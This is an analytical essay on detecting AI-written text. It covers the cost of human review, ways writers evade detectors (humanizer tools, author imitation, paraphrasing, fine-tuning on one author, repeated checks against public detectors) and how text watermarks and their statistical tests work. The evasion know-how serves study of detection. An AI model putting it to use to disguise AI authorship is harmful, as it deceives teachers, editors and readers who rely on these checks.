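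Peer review has the same imbalance. Desai and colleagues worked with 15,000 reviews from one machine-learning conference, ICML 2020, and having five experts read that many would cost about $210,000. The conference couldn't rely on its own reviewers to do it for free, either. *LLM or Human?* (2026) cites a survey in which peer reviewers in human–computer interaction judged the authorship of abstracts no better than chance. A model would be far cheaper, but it might also identify the reviewers, since Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the author of 55% of those anonymous reviews.

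*Beyond Detection* (2026) cites an estimate that AI wrote over 5% of recently published Wikipedia articles. Wikipedia's volunteers have reduced how much they need to read with a rule that lets an administrator delete an article for containing a leftover chatbot phrase, which takes seconds to spot.

For some texts, money is better spent checking the content than finding out who wrote it. A software maintainer who receives a bug report has to check whether the bug exists, whoever wrote the report. Asking for a short test that triggers the bug would shift some of that work back to the sender.

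### Letting machines screen first

A detector could scan every text, leaving people to review only those it flags. Take the earlier example of a million texts, of which AI wrote 10%, and a detector that catches 99% of those. Suppose the panel performs as well as it did in the study, so that it recognises 149 of every 150 AI texts and never mistakes a human text for AI.

| Detector's false-positive rate | Texts flagged | Human texts among them | Cost of review | Cost per human text cleared |
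|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108,000 | 9,000 | $1.5 million | $170 |
| 0.0041% | 99,037 | 37 | $1.4 million | $38,000 |

With the weaker detector, review is clearly useful. The panel clears all 9,000 wrongly flagged people and mistakenly clears 660 AI texts. With a detector as good as Pangram's reported figures, it clears 37 people and the same 660 AI texts, so about 95% of the texts it clears are AI-generated. The panel costs almost as much as before because it spends nearly all its time on texts the detector labelled correctly. A university might still think it worthwhile to clear those 37 people, but it couldn't treat the panel's verdict as more reliable than the detector's.

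The assumption that the panel never flags a human text is also optimistic. The panel sees only the human texts that the detector mistook for AI writing. If the experts rely on some of the same features, such as stock phrases and tidy sentences, they will tend to repeat the detector's mistakes. Reviewers who know that every text has been flagged may also be inclined to agree. Mixing in unflagged texts would reduce that problem, but each one would cost $14.10 to review.

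Human review can't catch the AI texts that the detector misses, because no reader sees them. The detector misses 1,000 in the example, but it could miss many more if writers use unusual models. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), Pangram flagged 97% of the texts that ordinary models wrote from a prompt, but only 3% of those from models fine-tuned on particular authors' books. A two-stage system would have passed the remaining 97% of the fine-tuned models' texts without showing them to anyone. Lowering the detector's threshold might catch some of them, but it would also send more human texts to the panel.

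Having the panel check a random sample of unflagged texts is a partial remedy. In the example, though, a sample of 1,000 would cost $14,100 and contain about one AI text. If the panel's true false-positive rate were 2%, it would also wrongly flag about 20 human texts, so the result would be useless for estimating what the detector had missed.

People are probably more useful in the second stage if they look at something other than the text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends evidence such as keystroke logs or video of the writing session, used under rules that the whole institution has agreed on instead of ones each instructor improvises. The $14.10 that five readers cost would also pay for a teacher to spend half an hour asking the student how the essay's argument works.

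## How easily can a writer who expects to be checked remove the signs?

A writer can remove the best-known signs of AI writing by adding a sentence or two of instructions to the prompt. The better detectors measure much more than those signs, so getting past them usually takes more work or a paid tool. The effort required depends on the detector and can change within months.

### The familiar signs

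Words such as "delve", "underscore" and "pivotal" became much more common in academic papers after ChatGPT's release. Any one of them is weak evidence of AI use, because people used them before, but they tend to occur together. In 2024, 59% of the biomedical papers that contained "delve" also contained "underscore", according to *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025).

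Sentence structure is another sign. In *Humanized but Still True?*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) prompted models to rewrite passages by US federal agencies in what amounts to a caricature of AI prose. The models were told to open most sentences with connectives such as "Furthermore", turn verbs into noun phrases, hedge, and keep sentences between 22 and 30 words long. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which measure predictability, did worse than chance on the rewrites by 2026 models, tending to rate the human originals as more AI-like. So a text can be full of the signs readers look for and still pass some detectors.

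The most famous sign is the em dash. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) points out that most keyboards have no key for it, so people who type one often do so deliberately, whereas a model produces it like any other token. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) traces models' use of em dashes to training on Markdown, a notation for headings and bullet points. On this account, a model told to write plain prose still marks off its points visibly, and it uses the em dash because that mark is still available. This would explain why em dashes often survive such an instruction.

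People disagree about what AI sounds like. Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Contextuality and Contradictions*, compared 74 surveys of students in Vermont with the reasons that English Wikipedia's editors gave in about 6,000 tags marking articles as AI-generated. The students associated AI with neutrality and a lack of emotion, whereas the editors associated it with enthusiasm and a promotional tone. Each group seems to have noticed whatever was out of place in its own setting. (Three editors placed 70% of all the tags, so the Wikipedia results may largely reflect the habits of a few people.)

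### Why a published sign loses value

Suppose a word appears in 20% of AI texts and 2% of human ones, so finding it multiplies the odds of AI authorship by ten. Somebody publishes this, and half of the people who submit AI text start deleting the word. Meanwhile, human use doubles because people have been reading so much AI prose. The word now appears in 10% of AI texts and 4% of human ones, so finding it multiplies the odds by only 2.5. A reader who still relies on it will catch half as many AI texts as before and suspect twice as many innocent people.

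In March and April 2024, researchers publicly linked words such as "intricate" and "realm" to ChatGPT. Geng and Trotta (2025), in *Human-LLM Coevolution*, counted words in the abstracts of about 1.3 million papers posted to the preprint server arXiv since 2018. They found that the use of those words began to fall in April 2024, while the use of "significant", which ChatGPT also favours, kept rising. Geng and Trotta think authors avoided the words that had been linked to ChatGPT but overlooked "significant", a more ordinary word.

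Another group of researchers credited the decline to GPT-4o, but OpenAI released that model in May, after the decline had begun. Later models probably did contribute, since GPT-5.4 uses em dashes sparingly. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg looked for the same pattern more systematically in *LLM Detection as an Intervention* (2026), using the 100 words whose frequency in computer-science abstracts changed most in each three-year period. Many more style words rose and then fell in 2022–2025 than in any of the eight earlier periods. They say their analysis can't separate the effects of authors' choices from those of changes in the models.

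A writer can also use a list of signs as a list of things to avoid. In January 2026 the entrepreneur Siqi Chen released a plugin that gives Claude 24 patterns to avoid, taken from the guide by Wikipedia's volunteers, according to an Ars Technica article excerpted in beSpacific's *Wikipedia volunteers spent years cataloging AI tells*. Chen wrote that the list is so detailed that "you can just tell your LLM to… not do that".

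Telling a model to avoid suspicious words doesn't always remove them. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o-mini to avoid four such words, it used them less often but didn't stop. A person who writes "delve" out of habit may not know that anyone finds it suspicious. Saying that text sounds like AI can also be an insult. When Morgenstern and colleagues showed students a conversation in which somebody remarks "this feels very chatgpt", some read it as a put-down rather than a claim about who wrote the text.

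A trained classifier depends much less on any one word than a human reader with a checklist does, because it can use thousands of weaker patterns. To evade the classifier, a writer has to change the style as a whole.

### Imitating a particular writer

Epoch AI tested a way to remove the signs without a special tool, by asking the model to imitate a particular writer. The researchers collected 495 human passages of roughly 500 words, five from each of 99 well-known bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. For each author, they showed the five passages to Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and asked each model for a new piece in the same style on a subject of its choice. Each model then wrote a second piece on the same subject from a plain prompt, such as "Write a short story about a lost dog". This gave 297 imitations and 297 plainly prompted passages.

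They ran everything through the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors at default settings:

| | Pangram | GPTZero | OriginalityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, plain prompt | 0% | 1% | 0.3% |
| AI passages missed, imitation | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| – fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| – blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| – scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

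Each detector missed at most one of the 99 scientific passages written from a plain prompt, so scientific writing isn't hard to classify in itself. Perhaps a model can match a scientist's conventional prose from five samples more easily than a novelist's. The model also mattered, since Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations but only 4 of Claude's.

Some of these misses were "Mixed" verdicts from Pangram or GPTZero, which Epoch AI counted as misses because a model had written each imitation in full. If "Mixed" counts as a detection, Pangram's miss rate for imitations falls from 10.1% to 6.1% and GPTZero's from 10.8% to 8.8%. Neither detector labeled a human passage "Mixed", so this change would have caused no false positives here. But "Mixed" would be a poor basis for an accusation in a school that allows some AI editing.

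The sample for each combination of genre and model is small, and Epoch AI tested no other method of evasion. The imitated authors are also well known, so the models may have seen much more of their writing in training than the five passages. An imitation of an unknown student might be less convincing. Still, the writer needed only a longer prompt, even though Pangram had already announced that the version before this test was three times better at catching texts whose prompts asked the model to evade detection. Most imitations were caught, so a writer who used this method for every assignment would probably be found out eventually.

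### Paraphrasing

Having a second model rewrite the text can backfire. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) used a small model to paraphrase 400 ChatGPT texts lightly, and every detector separated them from human writing at least as well as before. The second model had apparently added patterns of its own. Heavier rewriting pushed the scores towards the middle of the scale, where the verdict depends on the threshold. In *HLPD* (2025), four rounds of automated revision lowered GPTZero's AI probability by 74%.

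Most of these tests paraphrase only the AI texts. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) also paraphrased the human texts, with each detector's threshold set to flag 1% of the original human texts. Binoculars then flagged 14% of the paraphrased human texts, and one version of Fast-DetectGPT flagged 20%, although the rates for several other detectors barely changed. People who run their own writing through a paraphrasing tool to improve their English may therefore be wrongly flagged much more often than the published false-positive rate suggests.

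### Humanizers

Results for commercial humanizers conflict so much that a single figure is nearly useless, as the record of one tool, Undetectable AI, shows.

In August 2025, Pangram (2025) reported catching 90.3% of Undetectable AI's output, the lowest rate among 20 humanizers in the company's own test. A year later, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reported that Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero caught at most 4% of the abstracts put through the same humanizer. Gemini 3 Flash had first rewritten 642 published abstracts in three ways, from polishing the original to composing a new abstract from the article. But when Wang and colleagues analysed the October 2026 results of a public leaderboard, which averages the scores of seven commercial detectors, Undetectable AI came last of 11 tools. Its output had an average human probability of 13%, compared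 with 96% for the best tool.

The texts, settings and detectors all differed. Karr and colleagues used short abstracts, and Pangram missed 13–19% of the AI versions even before they were disguised. Updates to both detectors and humanizers probably explain part of the difference too. Pangram has since released its fourth version and says it catches 98.83% of AI text run through 13 common humanizers, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. *IdeaLens* (2026), an outside comparison, used seven sets of humanized or otherwise altered AI texts. Pangram 4's catch rate was on average 4.9 percentage points lower on these than on the unaltered versions. The drop was 42.6 points for EditLens-3B, which estimates the amount of AI editing. Jabarian and Imas's earlier test had also found large differences between detectors on humanized text.

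A humanizer costs money and can also make the text less accurate. Wang and colleagues checked whether numbers, names and quoted phrases survived the rewriting. Each of the 11 tools on the leaderboard changed or dropped at least one such detail in 35–65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, some of which were only sample wordings, but 10 of the 11 tools altered a number or a name in at least a fifth of the documents. Only an AI system validated the checking program, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The tools that evaded detection best weren't reliably better or worse at keeping details intact.

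Cruder tools swap in synonyms, and Pangram mentions a student essay about "Martin Luther Ruler, Jr." Pangram also says that most of the humanized text it misses is so garbled that a reader would notice. If so, a teacher who reads the essays has some protection that a platform scanning millions of posts doesn't. Karr and colleagues didn't assess the quality of their humanized abstracts, nearly all of which evaded detection, so a journal editor might still spot problems in the writing. Practiced readers may also do better than software at catching humanized text, as the experts recruited by Russell and colleagues mostly did.

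### Models trained on one author

Retraining a model on somebody's writing hides the signs more thoroughly, and it need not damage the text. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared 30 versions of GPT-4o, each retrained on the complete works of one living author, with ordinary models that saw only 20 sample excerpts in the prompt. Retraining cut Pangram's detection rate from 97% to 3% and GPTZero's from 91% to zero. Neither detector flagged any of the human excerpts.

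These results come from only 30 excerpts by retrained models, each up to 450 words long, so 3% is one excerpt. By the usual rule of thumb, GPTZero's true detection rate could have been as high as 10%. The researchers also set a strict threshold of 0.9, and the detectors date from 2025. But the drop is far too large to be due to chance. Readers with graduate training in creative writing also preferred the retrained models' excerpts to those by human writers imitating the same authors.

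Training a model and generating 100,000 words cost between $25 and $276 per author, with a median of $81. That is very little for someone who wants to publish a novel, but the process is a lot of trouble for a student who wants to avoid writing one essay. Few students have written nearly as much as a novelist's complete works, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work with less material.

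### Who can adapt faster

A writer can check a draft with a public detector before handing it in, and needs only one version that passes. If each rewrite had an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 22 would pass would be 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Rewrites of the same text resemble each other, so the real chance is lower, but a detector's published miss rate still understates the risk from somebody who can keep trying. For Indicator's *What I learned running an adversarial test on an AI text detector*, a journalist found a weakness in Pangram during preliminary tests and designed 588 AI-generated samples around it. Pangram labeled 86% of them as human. He was still "relatively impressed" by how well the detector resisted attacks in general.

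The detector's maker can limit how many drafts a user may check, or show a verdict without a score. Either measure slows trial and error, but it also inconveniences honest writers who want to know whether their work will be flagged. A popular product is also hard to keep away from evaders. Pangram had 120,000 monthly users in June 2026, up from 2,700 a year earlier.

Retraining the detector is the stronger response. *DAMAGE* (2025) describes a detector trained on many humanized texts. The researchers then built a humanizer to defeat this detector and used it on 2,000 AI texts. The detector caught 93.2% of the results at its normal threshold, and all of them at a threshold that allowed 5% false positives. This suggests that the humanizer moved the text away from what the detector had learned to recognise without moving it much closer to human writing. The total variation distance was still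 large, so a better detector could catch what an older one had missed. A model trained on one author may be different, because its output may be closer to how a person writes.

Even where AI text differs greatly from human text, customers' tolerance for false accusations limits how much retraining can help. Pangram says some of its internal models detect humanized text almost perfectly, but it doesn't release them because they wrongly flag more human writing.

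The detector's maker does have one lasting advantage, because a submitted text stays the same while the detector improves. A novel that passes today may fail next year's version, so its author can never be sure it will stay undetected. The advantage is smaller for coursework, since few universities reopen grades. The University of Kentucky's *AI Detectors* also warns that the tools' effectiveness often changes in much less than a semester.

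### Does detection still deter people?

Defenders of detectors can reply that most people don't try to hide their use of AI. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time may not want to spend that time disguising the result. Detection may also deter people who could evade it but don't want to risk being caught, especially now that being flagged can have more serious consequences. Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram Dreams of a Slop-Free Future* lists Substack and the news-rating company NewsGuard among Pangram's recent partners. This reply is reasonable, but some incentives favor evasion.

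Jagadeesan and colleagues show why with a mathematical model of a writer who decides how much of the work to give to AI and how much to disguise. The writer maximises:

Quality of the text − penalty if flagged − effort of writing − effort of disguise

They prove that a detector can lead some writers to use AI more. Here is an example with invented numbers, in which the detector would flag either essay unless the student removes its clichés:

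| | Student's own essay | AI essay |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the arguments | 10 | 11 |
| Effort of writing | −3 | 0 |
| Loss of quality from clichés | −1 | −6 |
| **Total without a detector** | **6** | **5** |
| Effort of removing the clichés instead | −3 | −6.5 |
| **Total with a detector** | **4** | **4.5** |

The student in this model would write the essay without AI if there were no detector. A detector forces the student to remove clichés from either version, and the student then prefers the AI essay. A harsher penalty doesn't change this, because the student avoids it by cleaning up either essay. If disguise were impossible, a detector would never increase AI use in the model. The result shows that a detector can increase AI use, but not how often this happens. The effect also requires a detector that would flag the student's own writing, which the best current detectors do much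 less often than older ones.

Disguise also makes it hard to tell whether a detector is deterring anyone. A detector that catches 97% of plain AI text but only 4% of disguised text would catch 877 of 1,000 AI-written essays if a tenth were disguised, and 505 if half were. A university could easily mistake that 42% drop in flags for a drop in cheating. With half disguised, a researcher who assumed the old 97% catch rate would estimate AI's share of all essays at about 5% when it was 10%.

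A university that studied only its misconduct cases would also underestimate how often students disguise their text. If a tenth of students do so, only 4 of the 877 who are caught would have used a disguise, compared with 96 of the 123 who escape.

Some writers who don't hide their use of AI think they have followed the rules. Before applying the humanizer, Karr and colleagues asked Gemini only to improve human-written abstracts, and measured how often the detectors flagged the results. Pangram flagged 64% of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, and GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. These flags weren't necessarily errors, because the prompt asked for rewriting rather than grammar correction, and some institutions forbid AI rewriting. But where it is allowed, an author who had Gemini improve her own abstract followed the rules, yet was at least nine times as likely to be flagged as one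 who put a fully AI-written abstract through the humanizer.

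## How does a text watermark work, and how certain is its verdict?

A watermark is a pattern that a model's operator deliberately puts in the text, unlike the habits a style detector looks for, which the model just happens to have. The operator can create this pattern just by changing how the program randomly chooses each word, without hiding characters in the text or adding words.

To watermark a text, the program replaces the random number it would normally draw for each word with one that looks random but is calculated from a secret key and the last few words. Anyone with the key can later repeat the calculation and check whether the words of a text fit the results. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) compares this to a game of Monopoly in which the players take their moves from the digits of pi instead of rolling a die. The moves still look random, but someone who knows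 pi could later work out from a list of them where they came from.

### Green words and red words

The easiest design to follow is the one that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed. Before the model writes each token, the program does the following:

1. It combines the previous token with the key and turns them into a number, always the same number for the same input.
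2. It uses that number to divide the whole vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list" in an apparently random way.
3. It favours the green tokens when it draws the next one.

In the simplest version, the model never picks a red token. A person who knows nothing about the lists picks a green token about half the time, so the chance of writing 20 green tokens in a row is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. But some words have only one sensible successor. If "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model can't write the president's name.

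Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore prefer a softer version, which multiplies the probability of every green token by the same factor and then rescales all the probabilities so that they add up to 100%. The factor is e^*δ*, where the operator chooses *δ*. With *δ* = 2 it is about 7.4. Raschka (2026) uses the opening "The weather today is cold and" with four possible next words. If two of them happen to be green, their probabilities change like this:

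| Next word | List | Without watermark | With watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | red | 50% | 15.5% |
| overcast | green | 30% | 68.5% |
| gloomy | red | 15% | 4.6% |
| cloudy | green | 5% | 11.4% |

The chance of a green word rises from 35% to 80%. The adjustment has much less effect when one word is already very likely. If "Obama" has a probability of 99% and is red, its probability falls only to 93%.

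To check a text, the key holder recreates the lists and counts the green tokens. This takes very little computing, because it doesn't involve running the model. If *G* is the number of green tokens, *T* the number of all tokens and *γ* the share of the vocabulary that is green, the test score is:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

The top of the fraction is the number of green tokens beyond the number expected by chance, and the bottom is the typical size of chance variation. If half the vocabulary is green, a person writing 200 tokens would use about 100 green ones, give or take 7. If the text has 130, *z* is 30 / 7.07, or about 4.2. Without a watermark, the chance of a score at least that high is about 1 in 90,000.

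The checker can choose the false-positive rate first and work out the threshold from it. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried this with a small open model, OPT-1.3B, which continued news articles for 200 tokens. Each row below is based on about 500 texts, with half the vocabulary green:

| | Flag if *z* > 4 | Flag if *z* > 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated false positives per million human texts | 32 | 0.3 |
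| Watermarked texts caught, *δ* = 1 | 76.7% | 50.4% |
| Watermarked texts caught, *δ* = 2 | 98.4% | 97.8% |
| Watermarked texts caught, *δ* = 5 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

At *δ* = 2, the stricter threshold makes false positives about a hundred times rarer and increases the share of watermarked texts missed by only 0.6 percentage points. These runs produced no false positives, but 500 texts are too few to confirm rates this low.

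The calculated rate relies partly on the bell curve, which is a poor approximation far from the average. In the paper's opening example, a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and an unedited passage of 36 tokens contains 28 green ones, where a person would be expected to write 9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues put the probability of this happening by chance at about 6 in 100 trillion, but an exact count gives about 5 in 100 billion, several hundred times more. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the *z*-score produces more false positives than expected, and uses an exact binomial calculation instead. The correction matters little for 130 green tokens out of 200, where the exact probability is about 1 in 75,000.

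Repetition is a more serious problem, because the same pair of tokens always gets the same colour. Suppose a human-written article of 1,000 tokens contains "Barack Obama" 40 times, and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack". All 40 of those "Obama" tokens are then green, which raises the article's chance of scoring above 4 from 0.003% to about 0.3%. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each distinct pair only once.

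### Keeping the model's probabilities

The green-list watermark makes "grey" much less likely than it would be without the watermark. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, had already found a way to avoid that when he first described watermarking publicly in November 2022. He gives the details in a podcast interview, Filan and Aaronson (2023).

In his scheme, the key and the preceding tokens give each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the program picks whichever token has the highest value of *r*^(1/*p*). For the weather example, with invented values of *r*:

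| Next word | *p* | *r* | *r*^(1/*p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| **overcast** | **0.30** | **0.90** | **0.70** |
| gloomy | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.23 |
| cloudy | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.36 |

"Overcast" wins. "Cloudy" has a higher *r*, but because the model thinks it unlikely, its *r* would have to be above 0.98 to win.

If *r* is random as far as the reader can tell, each token wins with exactly the probability the model gave it. For a token with probability *p*, the chance that *r*^(1/*p*) is below some value *x* is *x*^*p*, so the density of *r*^(1/*p*) at *x* is *px*^(*p*−1). The other tokens' probabilities add up to 1 − *p*, so the chance that all of them score below *x* is *x*^(1−*p*). The product of the two is *p* for every *x* between 0 and 1, so the token's total chance of winning is *p*.

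A checker can calculate the values of *r* from the key and the text alone. It doesn't need the model's probabilities, which it usually can't calculate because it doesn't have the prompt. The checker adds up ln(1 / (1 − *r*)) for all the tokens. Without a watermark, the average is 1 per token. With a watermark, it is 1.5 where the model had two equally likely options and 2.08 where it had four. Where the model had only one option, the average is 1 with or without a watermark, so those tokens don't help distinguish the two.

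Aaronson proved that the number of tokens required grows in proportion to:

(1 / entropy²) × ln(1 / error rate)

Entropy here means the average amount of choice the model has per token. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024) explains the entropy of a particular text as the number of random bits used to draw it. By that measure, continuing "So long and thanks for" with "all the", which had a probability of 34%, used about 1.6 bits. Halving the entropy per token quadruples the length of text needed for detection, but reducing the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. Aaronson says in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* that Hendrik Kirchner, an OpenAI engineer, built a prototype and that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal.

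One drawback is that once the key is fixed, the choice of words is no longer random, so the same prompt gives the same answer every time. The operator can avoid this by mixing in some ordinary randomness, but that weakens the signal.

### A tournament between words

SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind developed for its Gemini chatbot, also keeps the model's average probabilities but leaves in some real randomness. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes the method, which picks each token by a knockout tournament. Anthropic says that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text.

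The program uses the key and the last four tokens to give every word in the vocabulary a series of scores, each 0 or 1. For a tournament of three rounds, each word needs three scores. Let these be 1, 0, 1 for "grey", 0, 1, 0 for "overcast", 0, 0, 1 for "gloomy" and 1, 0, 0 for "cloudy". The program then draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities, so likely words tend to appear several times, and pairs them up. In each round, the word with the higher score for that round wins, and a coin flip settles any ties. One possible tournament looks like this:

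| Round | Matches | Winners |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey–overcast, grey–gloomy, overcast–overcast, grey–cloudy | grey, grey, overcast, cloudy (on a coin flip) |
| 2 | grey–overcast, grey–cloudy | overcast, grey (on a coin flip) |
| 3 | overcast–grey | grey |

The model writes "grey", whose three scores average 0.67. To check a text, the key holder averages the scores of all its tokens. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, and watermarked text tends to score higher. The experiments mostly used 30 rounds. Running those rounds one by one would require about a billion candidates per token, so the software can instead calculate how each round changes all the probabilities at once.

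The tournament doesn't favour any word on average over all possible keys. In a match between two different words, the key is equally likely to favour either one, and in a match between two copies of the same word it makes no difference. This holds only for matches between two candidates. In a three-way match between two copies of "grey" and one "overcast", "grey" should win two-thirds of the time but wins only 58%, because both copies have the same score. An operator can use bigger matches to strengthen the watermark, but this somewhat reduces the quality of the text.

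Dathathri and colleagues found that the two-candidate version was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in texts of the same length, particularly when the model had little choice of words. It also barely slowed generation, with a small Google model taking 15.6 milliseconds per token instead of 15.5.

Google then tested the watermark on real users. It sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an ordinary one, and analysed nearly 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller experiment, raters compared watermarked and ordinary answers to 3,000 questions. They showed no significant preference for either on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

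### Short texts and forced words

Every watermark needs enough text, and the amount depends on how strongly the model could favour the marked words. With half the vocabulary green, these are the lengths at which an average text reaches a *z* of 4:

| Share of tokens that are green | Tokens required |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 80% | 45 |
| 65% | 178 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 51% | 40,000 |

In the OPT experiment with *δ* = 2, the average was about 80%. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, a guide from the law firm ArentFox Schiff, compares a watermark to a coin weighted 51 to 49, whose bias shows after "hundreds of tosses". With a bias that small, even 10,000 tosses would only bring *z* to about 2, so a useful watermark has to be much stronger.

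A model can't favour marked words where only one word is right. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual prose has many such places, so it carries less of the watermark per page than an essay or a story. Code also carries less, because a loop that adds up a list of numbers looks much the same whoever writes it. Comments can carry more than the code itself because there are many ways to word them.

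Most of the texts that Kirchenbauer and colleagues failed to detect were of this kind. In one, which had a *z*-score of −1.13, the model had repeated a passage about a sports team almost word for word from its training data. Another was full of dates and times in a fixed format. When the researchers left out the quarter of the texts with the lowest entropy, they detected all the others.

Proofreading leaves even less for a detector to find. Suppose Claude corrects 30 tokens in a student's 1,000-token essay, and all 30 are green. About 485 of the student's own 970 tokens are also green, so the total is 515 and *z* is only 0.95. Anthropic says a proofread text may contain too few corrections for its detector to register. A translation leaves much more to find, because Claude chooses every word of it.

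Better models may be harder to watermark. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, and that training on human feedback can also increase this certainty. Post-training can therefore make watermarking harder, even though it also gives models the assistant's style that Pangram recognises, as Anand and colleagues found.

Users can also reduce the randomness by lowering the temperature. At temperature 0, SynthID-Text has no random choices left to influence. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that several older Claude models may not reliably carry the watermark when a developer changes the temperature or similar settings.

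### Undetectable to whom?

Anthropic says that readers can't distinguish watermarked text from ordinary text. That is probably true of a single answer, but a determined user might find evidence of a watermark by sending many prompts. Suppose someone asks a model, in a thousand separate conversations, to flip a coin and begin its answer with the same five words. Under Aaronson's scheme, without any extra randomness, those words and the key fix every *r*. If the model assigns equal probability to heads and tails, it will give the same answer every time, whereas an unwatermarked model would give each about 500 times. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) uses tests that rely on similar low-entropy answers to find both this type of watermark and the green-list type.

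Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir designed a watermark that such tests can't find. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) summarises what they proved:

- *Undetectability:* without the key, no practical algorithm can distinguish the watermarked model from the ordinary one.
- *Soundness:* the checker almost never flags a text that somebody wrote without knowing the key.
- *Completeness:* the checker almost always recognises the model's output, provided it contains enough entropy.

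The program begins every answer with ordinary random choices. Once those choices contain enough entropy, it starts watermarking and uses the opening they produced to determine the rest. After the equivalent of 100 coin flips, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible openings. Practically no two answers will share one, so a user won't see the program repeat the choices that follow from a particular opening.

The guarantee covers everyone who lacks the key, even a rival laboratory that can send the model millions of prompts. The key holder can detect the watermark easily. The proof assumes that one-way functions, calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse, exist. Nobody has proved that they do, but most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

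"Undetectable" here refers to the watermark, not to AI authorship. Pangram can recognise a chatbot's style equally well with or without an undetectable watermark. If the watermark changed Pangram's accuracy, Pangram could distinguish the watermarked model from the unwatermarked one, which the proof rules out.

The design has mostly remained theoretical, though cryptographers have extended it. According to *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, it generated text slowly and nobody had tested it properly in experiments by 2024. In 2023 Aaronson said he didn't know how to build a watermark that anyone could check but only the operator could insert. Later that year, *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* described one that uses a private key to insert the watermark and a public key to check it. Its text is indistinguishable from ordinary output only to people without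 the public key.

### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

When Anthropic announced its watermark in August 2026, critics objected that it would harm Claude's writing. The programmer Tim Bray pointed out that watermarking images is an old and reliable technique. Bray (2026) wrote in *Text Watermarking* that the "new and controversial" claim was that companies could do the same to text without making it worse.

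The critics' main argument, which ArentFox Schiff puts well, is that no two synonyms mean exactly the same thing, and a watermarked model writes "overcast" because of a key and not because the word fits best. This is a good objection to the green-list watermark, which cut the probability of "grey" from 50% to 15.5% in the earlier example. Kirchenbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger watermark may distort the text.

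This objection is weaker against the methods of Aaronson and SynthID-Text. Even without a watermark, a random number decides whether the model writes "overcast" or "grey". If "grey" is the better word, the model can give it a higher probability, which these methods preserve on average. BLOPIG's *Claude now watermarks its text* explains that the watermark changes only the random draw, not the model's calculation before it.

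"On average" here means across all possible keys, but an operator may use the same key for a long time. The watermark then favours the same continuations whenever the same four words come before them, so answers to similar questions resemble each other more than they otherwise would. Dathathri and colleagues say that their standard setting somewhat reduces the diversity between responses. Nobody would notice this in a single email, but someone who asks for 50 names for a café, each in a new conversation, might get fewer distinct ones. The operator can reduce this effect by recording which contexts it has already used and not watermarking them again, but that takes more computing and makes the watermark harder to detect.

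According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking AI content, defended watermarking, saying that quality suffers only in very short texts. She said the drafters had discussed a threshold with the major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

Google's live test is good evidence that ordinary users don't mind SynthID-Text. It is weaker evidence about literary style, because most people who click thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer are probably not judging its word choice. They would also miss a small loss of variety, since each person saw one answer at a time. Anthropic reports that its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. A watermark therefore doesn't have to make a single answer worse, but nobody has shown that the same is true for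 a novelist who generates hundreds of pages with one key.

### How certain is a positive result?

The great advantage of a watermark over a style detector is that the operator can calculate its false-positive rate in advance, because the rate doesn't depend on how people write. With the green-list watermark, the key determines which words are green, regardless of the writer's style. A student who has just learned English is therefore no more likely to match the key than a novelist is, as long as the checker ignores repeated phrases. Goedecke similarly argues that a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce Claude's watermark by accident.

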